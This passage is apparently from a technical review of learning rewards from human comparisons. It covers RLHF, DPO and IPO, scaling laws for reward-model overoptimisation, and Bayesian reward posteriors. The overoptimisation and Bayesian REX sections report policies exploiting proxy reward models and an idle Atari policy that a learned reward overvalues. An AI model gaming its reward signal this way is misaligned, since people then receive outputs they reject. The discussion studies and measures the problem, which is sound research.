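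They also trained a language model to write less toxic text by comparing single sentences. SP3O did better than an online version of Direct Preference Optimization and about as well as the third method, P3O. With longer texts, it reduced toxicity sooner while the other two slowed down. A program labelled each sentence only by its toxicity, so this experiment supports comparing short pieces but doesn't test the assumption about what people expect to come next.

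### Using advantage for whole segments

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) keep the regret model in *PAWS* but address a different weakness. An answer about a clip constrains only the sum of its steps' advantages. A total of −2 could come from one serious mistake or from four smaller ones of −0.5 each. Most methods nevertheless use the fitted function to judge single steps when they train the policy.

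PAWS fits an advantage function to the comparisons, then trains the policy to imitate the clips, weighting each whole clip by exp(total advantage / λ). With λ = 1, a clip with a total advantage of −1 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with −3. PAWS sets λ so that a fixed share of the clips, 10% in the robot-arm tests, effectively determines the update. The table gives average success rates on ten robot-arm tasks. Preference Transformer is a reward-model method in which the reward can depend on earlier steps.

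| Method | 50 answers | 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the clips without advantage weights | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 43% | 68% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Advantage of single steps | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS, advantage of whole clips | 51% | 78% |

The last two rows use the same type of network, so the gap between them comes from how the program uses the advantages. The labels came from an expert policy's action probabilities, which correspond to advantages, so the simulated labellers again matched the assumed model. The clips came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect whole-clip weights to work less well when a clip contains both good and bad actions.

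They also asked ten people to compare 50 pairs on each of two tasks, and trained a separate policy on each person's answers. On opening a door, the simpler version of PAWS succeeded 86% of the time, against 77% for Preference Transformer and 56% for Contrastive Preference Learning. On pressing a button, it reached 56% and Preference Transformer 55%, well within the margin of error. Contrastive Preference Learning also assumes regret, so its much lower score on the door task suggests that how the program turns the answers into a policy matters more here than the response model.

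## Comparing whole answers: reward models for language models

Developers of language models can largely avoid choosing between partial return and regret, because their labellers usually compare complete answers. The prompt is the start state, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the full answer is the trajectory. The reward model gives the answer a single score at the end. Partial return and regret predict the same choice because both answers start from the same prompt and run to completion, and adding a given token always leads to the same next state.

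The trajectories in Wilson and colleagues' queries also shared a start state, which is easy to arrange with a language model because a program can repeat a prompt any number of times.

Scoring whole answers also avoids the assumption that quality adds up over time. A news summary that confuses the victim with the culprit is bad even if every other word is right, and a single score can reflect this without dividing the penalty between words. But the score doesn't show where the mistake is, so the reinforcement learning algorithm has to find out, over many answers, which word choices tend to lead to high scores.

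### Learning to summarise

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, then repeated three steps.

1. Labellers compare pairs of summaries of the same post. The summaries come from the current model, from earlier models and from the people who wrote the posts.
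2. The program fits a reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise the predicted score.

The 2017 system sent out questions while the policy trained. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent large batches between rounds of training, which made it easier to check the quality of the labelers' answers. They had no systematic plan for choosing pairs and sampled from whichever models seemed most useful at the time.

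The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra output layer that produces one number, r. Stiennon and colleagues fitted it with the Bradley-Terry loss of 2017 but dropped the assumption that 10% of human judgments are random. The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

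People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the reward model to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had learned only from human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from length, since the models trained with the reward model wrote longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered the figure for the larger of them, with 6.7 billion parameters, by about 5 points to 65%. The reward model was also biased towards length. When a labeller had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

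### How often labellers agree

Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly compared the labellers' choices with their own. Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured agreement on a much broader range of tasks.

| Who answered | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
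| Two researchers | Summaries | 73% |
| A labeller and a researcher, same set of pairs | Summaries | 77% |
| Two labellers | Summaries, training data | 72% |
| Two labellers who supplied training data | Following instructions | 73% |
| Two labellers who did not | Following instructions | 77% |

Researchers comparing summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This pattern is what one would expect if errors fall mostly on close pairs. When the researchers discussed the pairs first, agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from details one of them had missed.

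The rate at which labellers agree differs from how accurate each one is. If every pair is equally hard and each person independently picks the more popular summary with probability p, two people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so an agreement rate of 72% implies that p is about 0.83. The majority of three such labellers would agree with a researcher of the same reliability 78% of the time. If labellers instead agreed completely on 44% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, two of them would also agree 72% of the time, but taking a majority wouldn't help. Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected if every pair is equally hard. They still usually collected one answer per pair so they could cover more pairs.

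Removing doubtful judgements didn't help either. Labellers' low-confidence judgements were less useful than the others but still improved the reward model, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers brought no gain.

### Rankings instead of pairs

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers, mostly to prompts submitted by customers. To collect comparisons faster, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

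At first, Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through it. With nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text eight times in one pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, so that the network scores each answer once and updates on the average loss over those pairs. This also saves computation, since nine scores are enough for 36 pairs.

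The 36 pairs contain less information than 36 separate comparisons would. There are 362,880 ways to order nine answers, so a ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so a labeller who would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A in separate comparisons has to break the cycle, and the reward model gets no evidence of it.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model could predict the preferences of people whose choices it had not been trained on. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with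 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

### The penalty for drifting away

Most of InstructGPT's comparisons showed answers from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The reward model is therefore most reliable for answers like those, while reinforcement learning moves the policy away from them. Both projects subtract a penalty from the score:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

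Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy in training and π₀ is the original model. If an answer is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the original model, the logarithm is 4.6. With β = 0.05, the value in Stiennon and colleagues' main runs, the penalty is 0.23. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence of the policy from the original model, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

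Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from producing answers very different from those the reward model has seen, and to discourage it from giving the same few answers every time.

### Direct Preference Optimization

With this penalty, the best policy has an exact formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it to train the policy on the comparisons directly. The method, known as DPO, starts from the same objective for each prompt:

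maximise E[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Define a new policy by reweighting the original one:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by β and rearranging gives

log Z − KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π\*. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because the sum runs over every possible text. But solving the formula for the score gives

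r(y) = β log [ π\*(y) / π₀(y) ] + β log Z

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers have the same prompt and so the same Z, which cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ]))

DPO adjusts π to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible under this formula. It keeps the Bradley-Terry model, including the assumption that every answer has a single score, but the score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. DPO needs no separate reward model and doesn't have to generate answers during training.

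Suppose β = 0.1 and the labellers' choices imply a score difference of 1, or a 73% preference for A. The policy then has to raise the odds of A against B by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000. Spread over an answer of 100 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.1 per token.

Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. The constant is harmless here, unlike in Knox and colleagues' gridworlds, because it is added to each answer's score only once.

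Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. It controlled the sentiment of generated text better than reinforcement learning on a reward model did, and its summaries and single replies were as good or better. But DPO often uses comparisons collected earlier, so labellers may never see answers from the policy being trained. The same arrangement had failed on Pong in 2017.

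The formula also depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls further. According to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Polish language model, this happens especially when the two answers are nearly identical. Bielik's developers used a variant that adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less probable than it was under the original model.

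### When every labeller agrees

If everyone who compares A with B picks A, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the score difference is infinite. DPO then pushes the probability of B towards zero, however large β is. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the drift penalty stops working when the data look most certain.

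When only a few people label each pair, they often all agree even though the wider population is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three labellers will all choose A about half the time. Most pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' data have only one label, which cannot reveal any disagreement.

A separate reward model is less prone to this problem because its training keeps the scores finite. For example, Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, and Stiennon and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. The scores then understate the apparent strength of the preference, and the drift penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early can replace some of it.

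Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to what the methods maximise. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, both DPO and reinforcement learning on a reward model maximise the average log-odds of beating another answer, minus the drift penalty. Raising a probability of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Their own method, Identity Preference Optimization or IPO, maximises the average probability of winning instead, which can't exceed 1. Its loss for each comparison is

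loss = [ log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − 1/(2β) ]²

where A is the chosen answer. DPO always gains from a wider gap, whereas IPO aims for a gap of 1/(2β) and penalises anything beyond it.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, the original model gives each a probability of 50%, and everyone prefers A. The table shows the final probability of A.

| Strength of the penalty, β | DPO | IPO |
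|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 100% | 51% |

If the labeller gives two opposite answers about the same pair, both methods do best with a gap of zero. A zero gap leaves the odds between A and B as they were in the original model, rather than making the two equally probable.

A fixed gap can also be too small. With β = 0.1, IPO raises the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one by a factor of exp(5), or about 148. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the original model favoured the rejected answer by more than that, the rejected answer remains more probable even when the loss is zero. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts a single comparison relative to the original model.

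Both DPO and IPO can rank answers wrongly when some pairs are compared much more often than others. In an example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), three answers have true scores of 1, 2 and 0. With 50 comparisons between the first and third answers and only 5 for each of the other pairs, DPO gives the best answer the lowest probability, 21%. With 10 comparisons of each pair, the best answer gets 48%. IPO also reverses the order in the uneven case. This happens when a policy isn't flexible enough to reproduce all the true scores, because the fit then favours the pairs that appear most often.

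Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible answers. These tests show the mechanism but not how much it matters for a language model.

### How much optimisation a reward model can bear

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, each with a different penalty. Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better than before. As optimisation increased further, labellers liked the summaries less although the predicted score kept rising, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people rejected.

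Measuring this decline precisely would take very many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs without errors, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured the gold score.

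They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows these formulas:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

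The constant a describes how quickly the score rises at first, and b how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2 (about 150 answers) and return to its starting value at d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

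Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but didn't exploit the proxy more. In these experiments, the drift penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

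Ordinary random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, optimisation still raises the true score, though more slowly than the proxy predicts. The true score falls only if the proxy's errors are more damaging than this on the answers that optimisation reaches.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers instead of a gold reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

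Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They treat the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

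gain ≤ s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons can at most identify the best relevant answer, and the best of n normal draws lies at most s√(2 log n) above the average. The K in the formula limits how far the policy can move towards that answer. Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of pairs achieves the same growth up to a constant factor, even with Bradley-Terry errors in the labels.

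More data therefore brings sharply diminishing returns. When comparisons are the limiting factor and p is close to 1, going from a thousand to a million of them raises the possible gain by only about 40%. The formula also suggests letting the policy drift until K is about log(pM). A smaller limit wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one lets the policy exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gain and fitted better than a straight line or a square root of the number of comparisons. The fit is surprisingly good, since the theory treats each answer's score as unrelated to the others, while a reward model is useful because it can score answers nobody has compared.

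### Is the right order enough?

Chatbot leaderboards also use the Bradley-Terry model, but with far more data per score. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites one with 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, or more than 26,000 for each. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, which is too little to estimate its score separately. The method works only because the network learns to predict scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently smooth true reward, the fitted score differences approach the true ones.

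They then question whether a reward model needs accurate differences, since it only has to put answers in the right order to pick the best one. They propose splitting up the pairs and training any standard classifier to predict whether a single answer won or lost its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score, which roughly measures how likely an answer is to beat a random opponent.

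Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs with six language models. A gold reward model provided the labels, of which 5% to 38% were wrong, and each fitted model then chose the best of 500 answers. The classifiers usually did better, but the Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. If 72% agreement between labellers is typical, about 17% to 28% of human labels go against the majority, which is in the range where the classifiers usually did better.

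But choosing the best of 500 answers tests only the order of the scores. Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, so the sizes of the differences between scores also matter. Suppose a cautious style always produces answers worth 1, while a bold style produces answers worth 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. The cautious style is better on average. A reward model that scored answers worth 0, 1 and 1.5 as 0, 1 and 5 would rank them correctly but favour the bold style. The strength of the drift penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. The experiments are good evidence for using classifiers in best-of-n sampling, but they don't show that classifiers can replace the Bradley-Terry model in reinforcement learning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead predicts more than a single score and includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

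Sun and colleagues also question whether compared answers need to share a start state. They had the gold model compare answers to different prompts, and reward models trained on these comparisons did better, especially when the answers to each prompt were very similar. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a labeller whose errors depend on the score difference makes fewer mistakes. The experiments had no human labellers, who might find it hard to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of tax law. DPO couldn't use such comparisons directly, because Z cancels only when both answers have the same prompt.

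### Where human comparisons still matter

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still described the later stages of language-model training as typically learning a reward from preferences, either as a separate model or implicitly, as DPO does. A language model already trained on human feedback can now compare the answers using written criteria, so people supply the criteria instead of the labels. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code that has tests, the check can serve as the reward without any comparisons.

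Many requests, such as those for a poem or advice, have no test that a program could run. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected from customers in the early 2020s for InstructGPT, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

Developers who have a reward model don't always need it for reinforcement learning. Bielik's developers trained a reward model and found that reinforcement learning on it did no better than DPO. A reward model can also help prepare the data for DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a procedure that removes every pair in which the rejected answer gets at least as high a reward score as the chosen one. This procedure has the same weakness as RIME's filter for robot tasks. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, for instance, the procedure discards the comparisons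 that could have corrected it.

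## Posteriors over learned rewards, 2020 to 2026

A neural reward model gives each trajectory a score, but no measure of how well the answers support that score. The Bayesian methods of 2012 to 2014 provided one, but only for small policies or short lists of features. Their samplers are impractical for a network that takes Atari images as input, because it has far too many weights. Later work therefore keeps a posterior over only part of the network or approximates one with several networks.

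### Sampling only the last layer

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, split the network in two. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to turn each game state s into 64 numbers, φ(s), and then freezes it. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

r(s) = w·φ(s)

Only the 64 weights in w remain uncertain. A trajectory's score is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over its states. The program computes Φ once per trajectory, so scoring 12 trajectories under a new w takes 768 multiplications and no further play. The response model is Bradley-Terry, and w always has norm 1.

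A dozen ranked games are too few for the network to learn which features matter, so it also trains on tasks that need no ranking. It learns to predict which action led from one state to the next, what state an action will lead to and how many steps separate two states, and to reconstruct the image.

Sampling 100,000 weight vectors with 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop. An older Bayesian method, which infers rewards from unranked demonstrations, would have needed more than ten hours of agent training on a graphics processor for each sample. The five minutes don't include training the features or the final agent, which played 50 million frames.

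In the main Atari tests, partly trained agents supplied 12 demonstrations per game, which were ranked by game score rather than by people. Brown and colleagues trained one agent on the average reward over the posterior and another on the MAP estimate. T-REX, an earlier method, fits a single reward network to the same rankings.

| Game | Best demonstration | Average reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
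| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

All the agents beat the best demonstration. Agents trained on the average reward never scored much worse than those trained on the MAP estimate, and on Enduro they scored 3.6 times as high.

### Bounding a policy's performance

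The posterior also gives a pessimistic estimate, or lower bound, of a policy's return. The program runs the policy 100 times, averages Φ, and multiplies the average by each sampled w. This gives one predicted return per sample, and the lower bound is the value that 95% of them exceed.

Brown and colleagues tested the bound on agents trained with the true score and on a policy that does nothing. In some games, this policy keeps the game running until the emulator stops it after about 100,000 steps. If the fitted reward is slightly positive at every step, these rewards add up and the policy appears excellent.

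| Policy | True score | Predicted return | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, trained agent | 2,587 | 58 | 32 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 0 | 103 | −1,557 |
| Seaquest, trained agent | 888 | 56 | 25 |
| Seaquest, doing nothing | 0 | 2,472 | 843 |

On Beam Rider, the average prediction is higher for the idle policy, but predictions vary so much across the sampled rewards that the lower bound reveals the problem. On Seaquest, nearly all the sampled rewards overvalue the idle policy, because they assign about 0.025 per step to both policies and the idle one lasts 44 times as long. Better players usually survive longer, so the rankings probably couldn't separate scoring from surviving. Adding one ranked clip of the idle policy lowered that policy's bound to −578.

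A low bound can also mean that a policy is unfamiliar. On Breakout, an agent that scored 401 had a bound of −370, because no demonstration had scored more than 32. After Brown and colleagues ranked one game by this agent and one by the idle policy, the agent's bound rose to 289.

### Two draws and one comparison

Bayesian REX learns from a fixed set of comparisons. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses a posterior to decide what the agent should try next in an unknown environment.

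1. Draw a model of the environment and a reward function from the posterior, and compute the best policy for that combination. Repeat with a second, independent draw.
2. Run both policies in the real environment.
3. Ask the labeller which trajectory was better.
4. Update the posterior over the environment with the observed transitions and the posterior over rewards with the answer.

The program thus runs each policy with the probability that it is the best one, given what it has learned so far. The two policies often differ while the posterior is wide, so the program explores, but as the posterior narrows, both draws increasingly lead to the same good policy. Wilson and colleagues' query by disagreement also draws two hypotheses, but it tries them out in a simulator. Novoseller and colleagues assume that every run happens in the real environment, so a bad run has real consequences.

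To infer the reward, the program counts how often each trajectory takes each action in each state. Let x be the difference between the two trajectories' counts, and let y be +1/2 or −1/2 depending on the answer. The estimate is a linear regression with a penalty k on large rewards:

M = k I + Σ x xᵀ

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y x

The program draws rewards from a normal distribution with mean r̂ and covariance proportional to M⁻¹. M depends on which pairs the labeller saw but not on the answers. Two opposite answers about the same pair cancel in the estimate, but they narrow the posterior as much as two identical answers would.

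Novoseller and colleagues prove the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. Regret here is the total return lost compared with always running the best policy. With S states and m actions, the expected regret after T steps eventually grows like

S √(2 m T log m)

so the loss per step tends to zero. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, trajectories of fixed length, and a utility that adds up over steps. It also replaces the Bradley-Terry curve with a straight line:

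P(A preferred to B) = 1/2 + u(A) − u(B)

So no two trajectories can differ in utility by more than 1/2. For six states and two actions, the formula gives about 10√T. With 50-step trajectories, this figure falls below the worst possible regret only after about a million steps, or 10,000 comparisons. The theorem shows that the method eventually works, but not that it needs few answers.

In simulations, it clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method and came close to a version that received the true rewards. The tasks were small: a six-state river environment, random environments with ten states, and Mountain Car on a 10 × 10 grid. Versions with a Gaussian process reward, which the theorem doesn't cover, often did best.

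### Starting from old comparisons

Developers often have many old comparisons of uncertain quality and can collect only a few new ones. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the old comparisons to form a starting posterior over the environment and the reward. Its method, PSPL, then collects new comparisons in the same way as Dueling Posterior Sampling. At the end, it returns the best policy under the MAP estimate. Only this final policy is evaluated, so bad runs during learning don't count against the method.

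Two numbers describe the labeller's competence. The first, β, is the inverse of the Bradley-Terry noise scale. The second, λ, measures how well the labeller knows the true reward. If θ is the vector of true reward weights, the labeller judges by a distorted version ϑ:

ϑ ~ N(θ, I / λ²)

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β ϑ·(φ(A) − φ(B))))

where φ(A) is the feature vector of trajectory A. The distortion is the same in every answer, so this model covers a form of systematic error that the plain probit and Bradley-Terry models leave out. Suppose the true weight on smooth movement is 0.2. With λ = 2, the labeller's own weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 around that value, so there is a 34% chance that they consistently favour jerky movement. With λ = 10, the chance is 2%.

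The model also limits how certain the program can become. If the prior on the smoothness weight has a standard deviation of 1 and λ = 2, unlimited answers still leave a standard deviation of 0.45, because the answers depend only on the labeller's version of the weight. Without λ, the posterior would shrink to a point, possibly in the wrong place. But the program needs a value for λ, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that nobody can estimate it reliably from one labeller in one environment, because that provides only a single draw of ϑ.

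The exact posterior has no closed form. To get an approximate sample, the program drops each new answer with probability 25% and each old one with probability 40%, shifts the prior at random, and finds the MAP estimate given the remaining answers. This resembles the bootstrapped ensemble of 2017, but the random shift also makes the samples differ where there are few answers.

Agnihotri and colleagues bound the final policy's expected loss. For S states, m actions, H steps per trajectory and K new questions, the bound is roughly proportional to

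√( δ S² m H³ / K )

where δ limits the probability that the old comparisons alone point to a wrong policy. Four times as many new questions halve the bound. The effect of the old comparisons is harder to believe. With N of them from an error-free labeller, δ is about exp(−N/4), so 1,000 comparisons shrink the bound by a factor of about 10⁵⁴. This holds even with a million states, although 1,000 pairs of 100-step trajectories can visit at most 200,000 of them. The published error formula also gives less knowledgeable labellers a lower error rate, contrary to the paper's own explanation. A related derivation in the appendix has the opposite sign.

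The experiments provide better evidence. On the river task and Mountain Car, PSPL had lower regret than Dueling Posterior Sampling that started from the same previously collected comparisons. Having more of these comparisons and more competent labellers both helped. PSPL did worse with wrong values of β or λ but still beat the other methods.

PSPL also produced higher-scoring images than Dueling Posterior Sampling in a test that began with 50,000 human comparisons of generated images. Training took 3.7 hours, compared with 3.5 for Dueling Posterior Sampling. A program used the same automatic quality score to answer new questions and to rate the final images, so the test shows that PSPL can optimise this score, but not that people would prefer the images. The test also ran for 100,000 rounds per group of prompts, far more than a person could answer.

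### Planning towards uncertainty

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, use uncertainty to choose every action, not just whole policies. Their program trains one ensemble of networks to predict rewards, another to predict how the environment responds to actions, and a third to predict the value of what follows. Before each step, it samples 512 action sequences of 7 or 11 steps, refines the best ones, takes the first action of the resulting plan, and starts again. The score of a sequence is

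Σ γᵗ (reward + a × reward uncertainty + b × dynamics uncertainty) + γᴴ (value + c × value uncertainty)

The program adjusts a, b and c during training. If a coefficient on uncertainty is 1, a plan with a predicted total of 4 and an uncertainty of 2 beats a safe plan worth 5. When the labels run out, the agent switches to an ordinary learned policy.

The tests covered ten simulated robot-arm tasks, and an error-free program gave 500 to 10,000 answers per task. Each figure below is the success rate averaged over training, so faster learning raises it.

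| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| No value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
| No dynamics uncertainty in planning | 69.8% |
| Without its rule for choosing questions | 69.3% |
| None of these parts | 62.6% |
| RUNE, an earlier method with a bonus for reward uncertainty | 60.8% |

Uncertainty about how the environment responds mattered much more to planning than uncertainty about the reward, which contributed almost nothing. The experiments needed only part of one data-centre GPU at a time.

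The rule for choosing questions adds the ensemble's average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the spread of its predictions. If all the networks predict 99%, the pair scores 0.99, although the answer would add almost no information. If three networks predict 10%, 50% and 90%, the pair scores only 0.9, although its information gain is 0.35 bits. The rule still beat selection by disagreement on the harder tasks. Nabail and colleagues designed it to favour clips with high predicted reward, and asking about these clips may help the agent more than improving the reward model everywhere.

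### Choosing comparisons for language models

Training several complete copies of a large reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers often keep one pretrained language model and train several small output networks on top of it, as *RewardUQ* (2026) describes. Others put a normal prior on the last layer's weights and approximate the posterior. Bayesian REX does much the same by sampling.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) combines a network that models reward uncertainty with a rule that chooses comparisons for the information they provide. The reward model and the language model both keep learning as labels arrive. With Google's Gemma models, this method used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary training on a fixed set of 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that one million labels would match one billion.

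Question selection accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, because the method also trains online and adds a small positive amount to every reward signal. The reduction does not extend to computation, which may well increase per label because the program has to keep generating answers and updating both models.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat training on fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Its two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. Like UBP2's rule, they can select pairs whose preference labels are easy to predict. Bıyık and colleagues' information gain criterion would avoid such pairs, but they use it to learn the reward, whereas Melikidze and colleagues want pairs that are useful for training the language model.

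### Whether the uncertainty is trustworthy

A posterior over the last layer covers only the rewards that the frozen features can express. When Brown and colleagues trained the features without the rankings, agents scored below 200 on Beam Rider and zero on Enduro. The sampler still had the same rankings, but no choice of weights could make up for poor features. Training the features on the rankings creates a different problem, because Bayesian REX then learns the features and infers the weights from the same 12 games. This counts some evidence twice and probably makes the posterior too narrow.

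Small ensembles provide fewer reward hypotheses to compare. Brown and colleagues trained five reward networks on the same demonstrations and found that the ensemble's lower bounds on policy performance were less informative than those from Bayesian REX. On Beam Rider, the ensemble's bound was far lower for the best of four trained agents than for the worst. Varying the predictions with dropout made it possible to identify the idle policy on Beam Rider and Space Invaders, but often not on the other three games.

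Nabail and colleagues tested whether their ensembles' uncertainty could indicate risk. They reversed the sign of the uncertainty terms after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain actions. Success fell from 86% to 51% at pressing a coffee machine's button and from 78% to 31% at opening a drawer. They suspect that the uncertainty is useful for exploration but not a reliable measure of risk. Their regret guarantee assumes Gaussian processes whose error bars are correct, and they acknowledge that neural ensembles may not meet this condition.

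A wrong response model can produce false certainty even with perfect features and exact sampling. For example, a failed robot grasp can look successful from the camera's position. Suppose one reward function scores this grasp 1 above a genuine attempt, while the true one scores it 1 below. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each time a misled rater prefers the failed grasp, the odds in favour of the wrong reward are multiplied by 2.7. Starting from even odds, they reach 22,000 to 1 after ten such answers.

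Calibration tests check whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a reward model assigns a probability of 90% to each of 100 choices and labellers make only 75 of them, the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The expected calibration error groups predictions by probability and averages these gaps across groups, weighted by group size.

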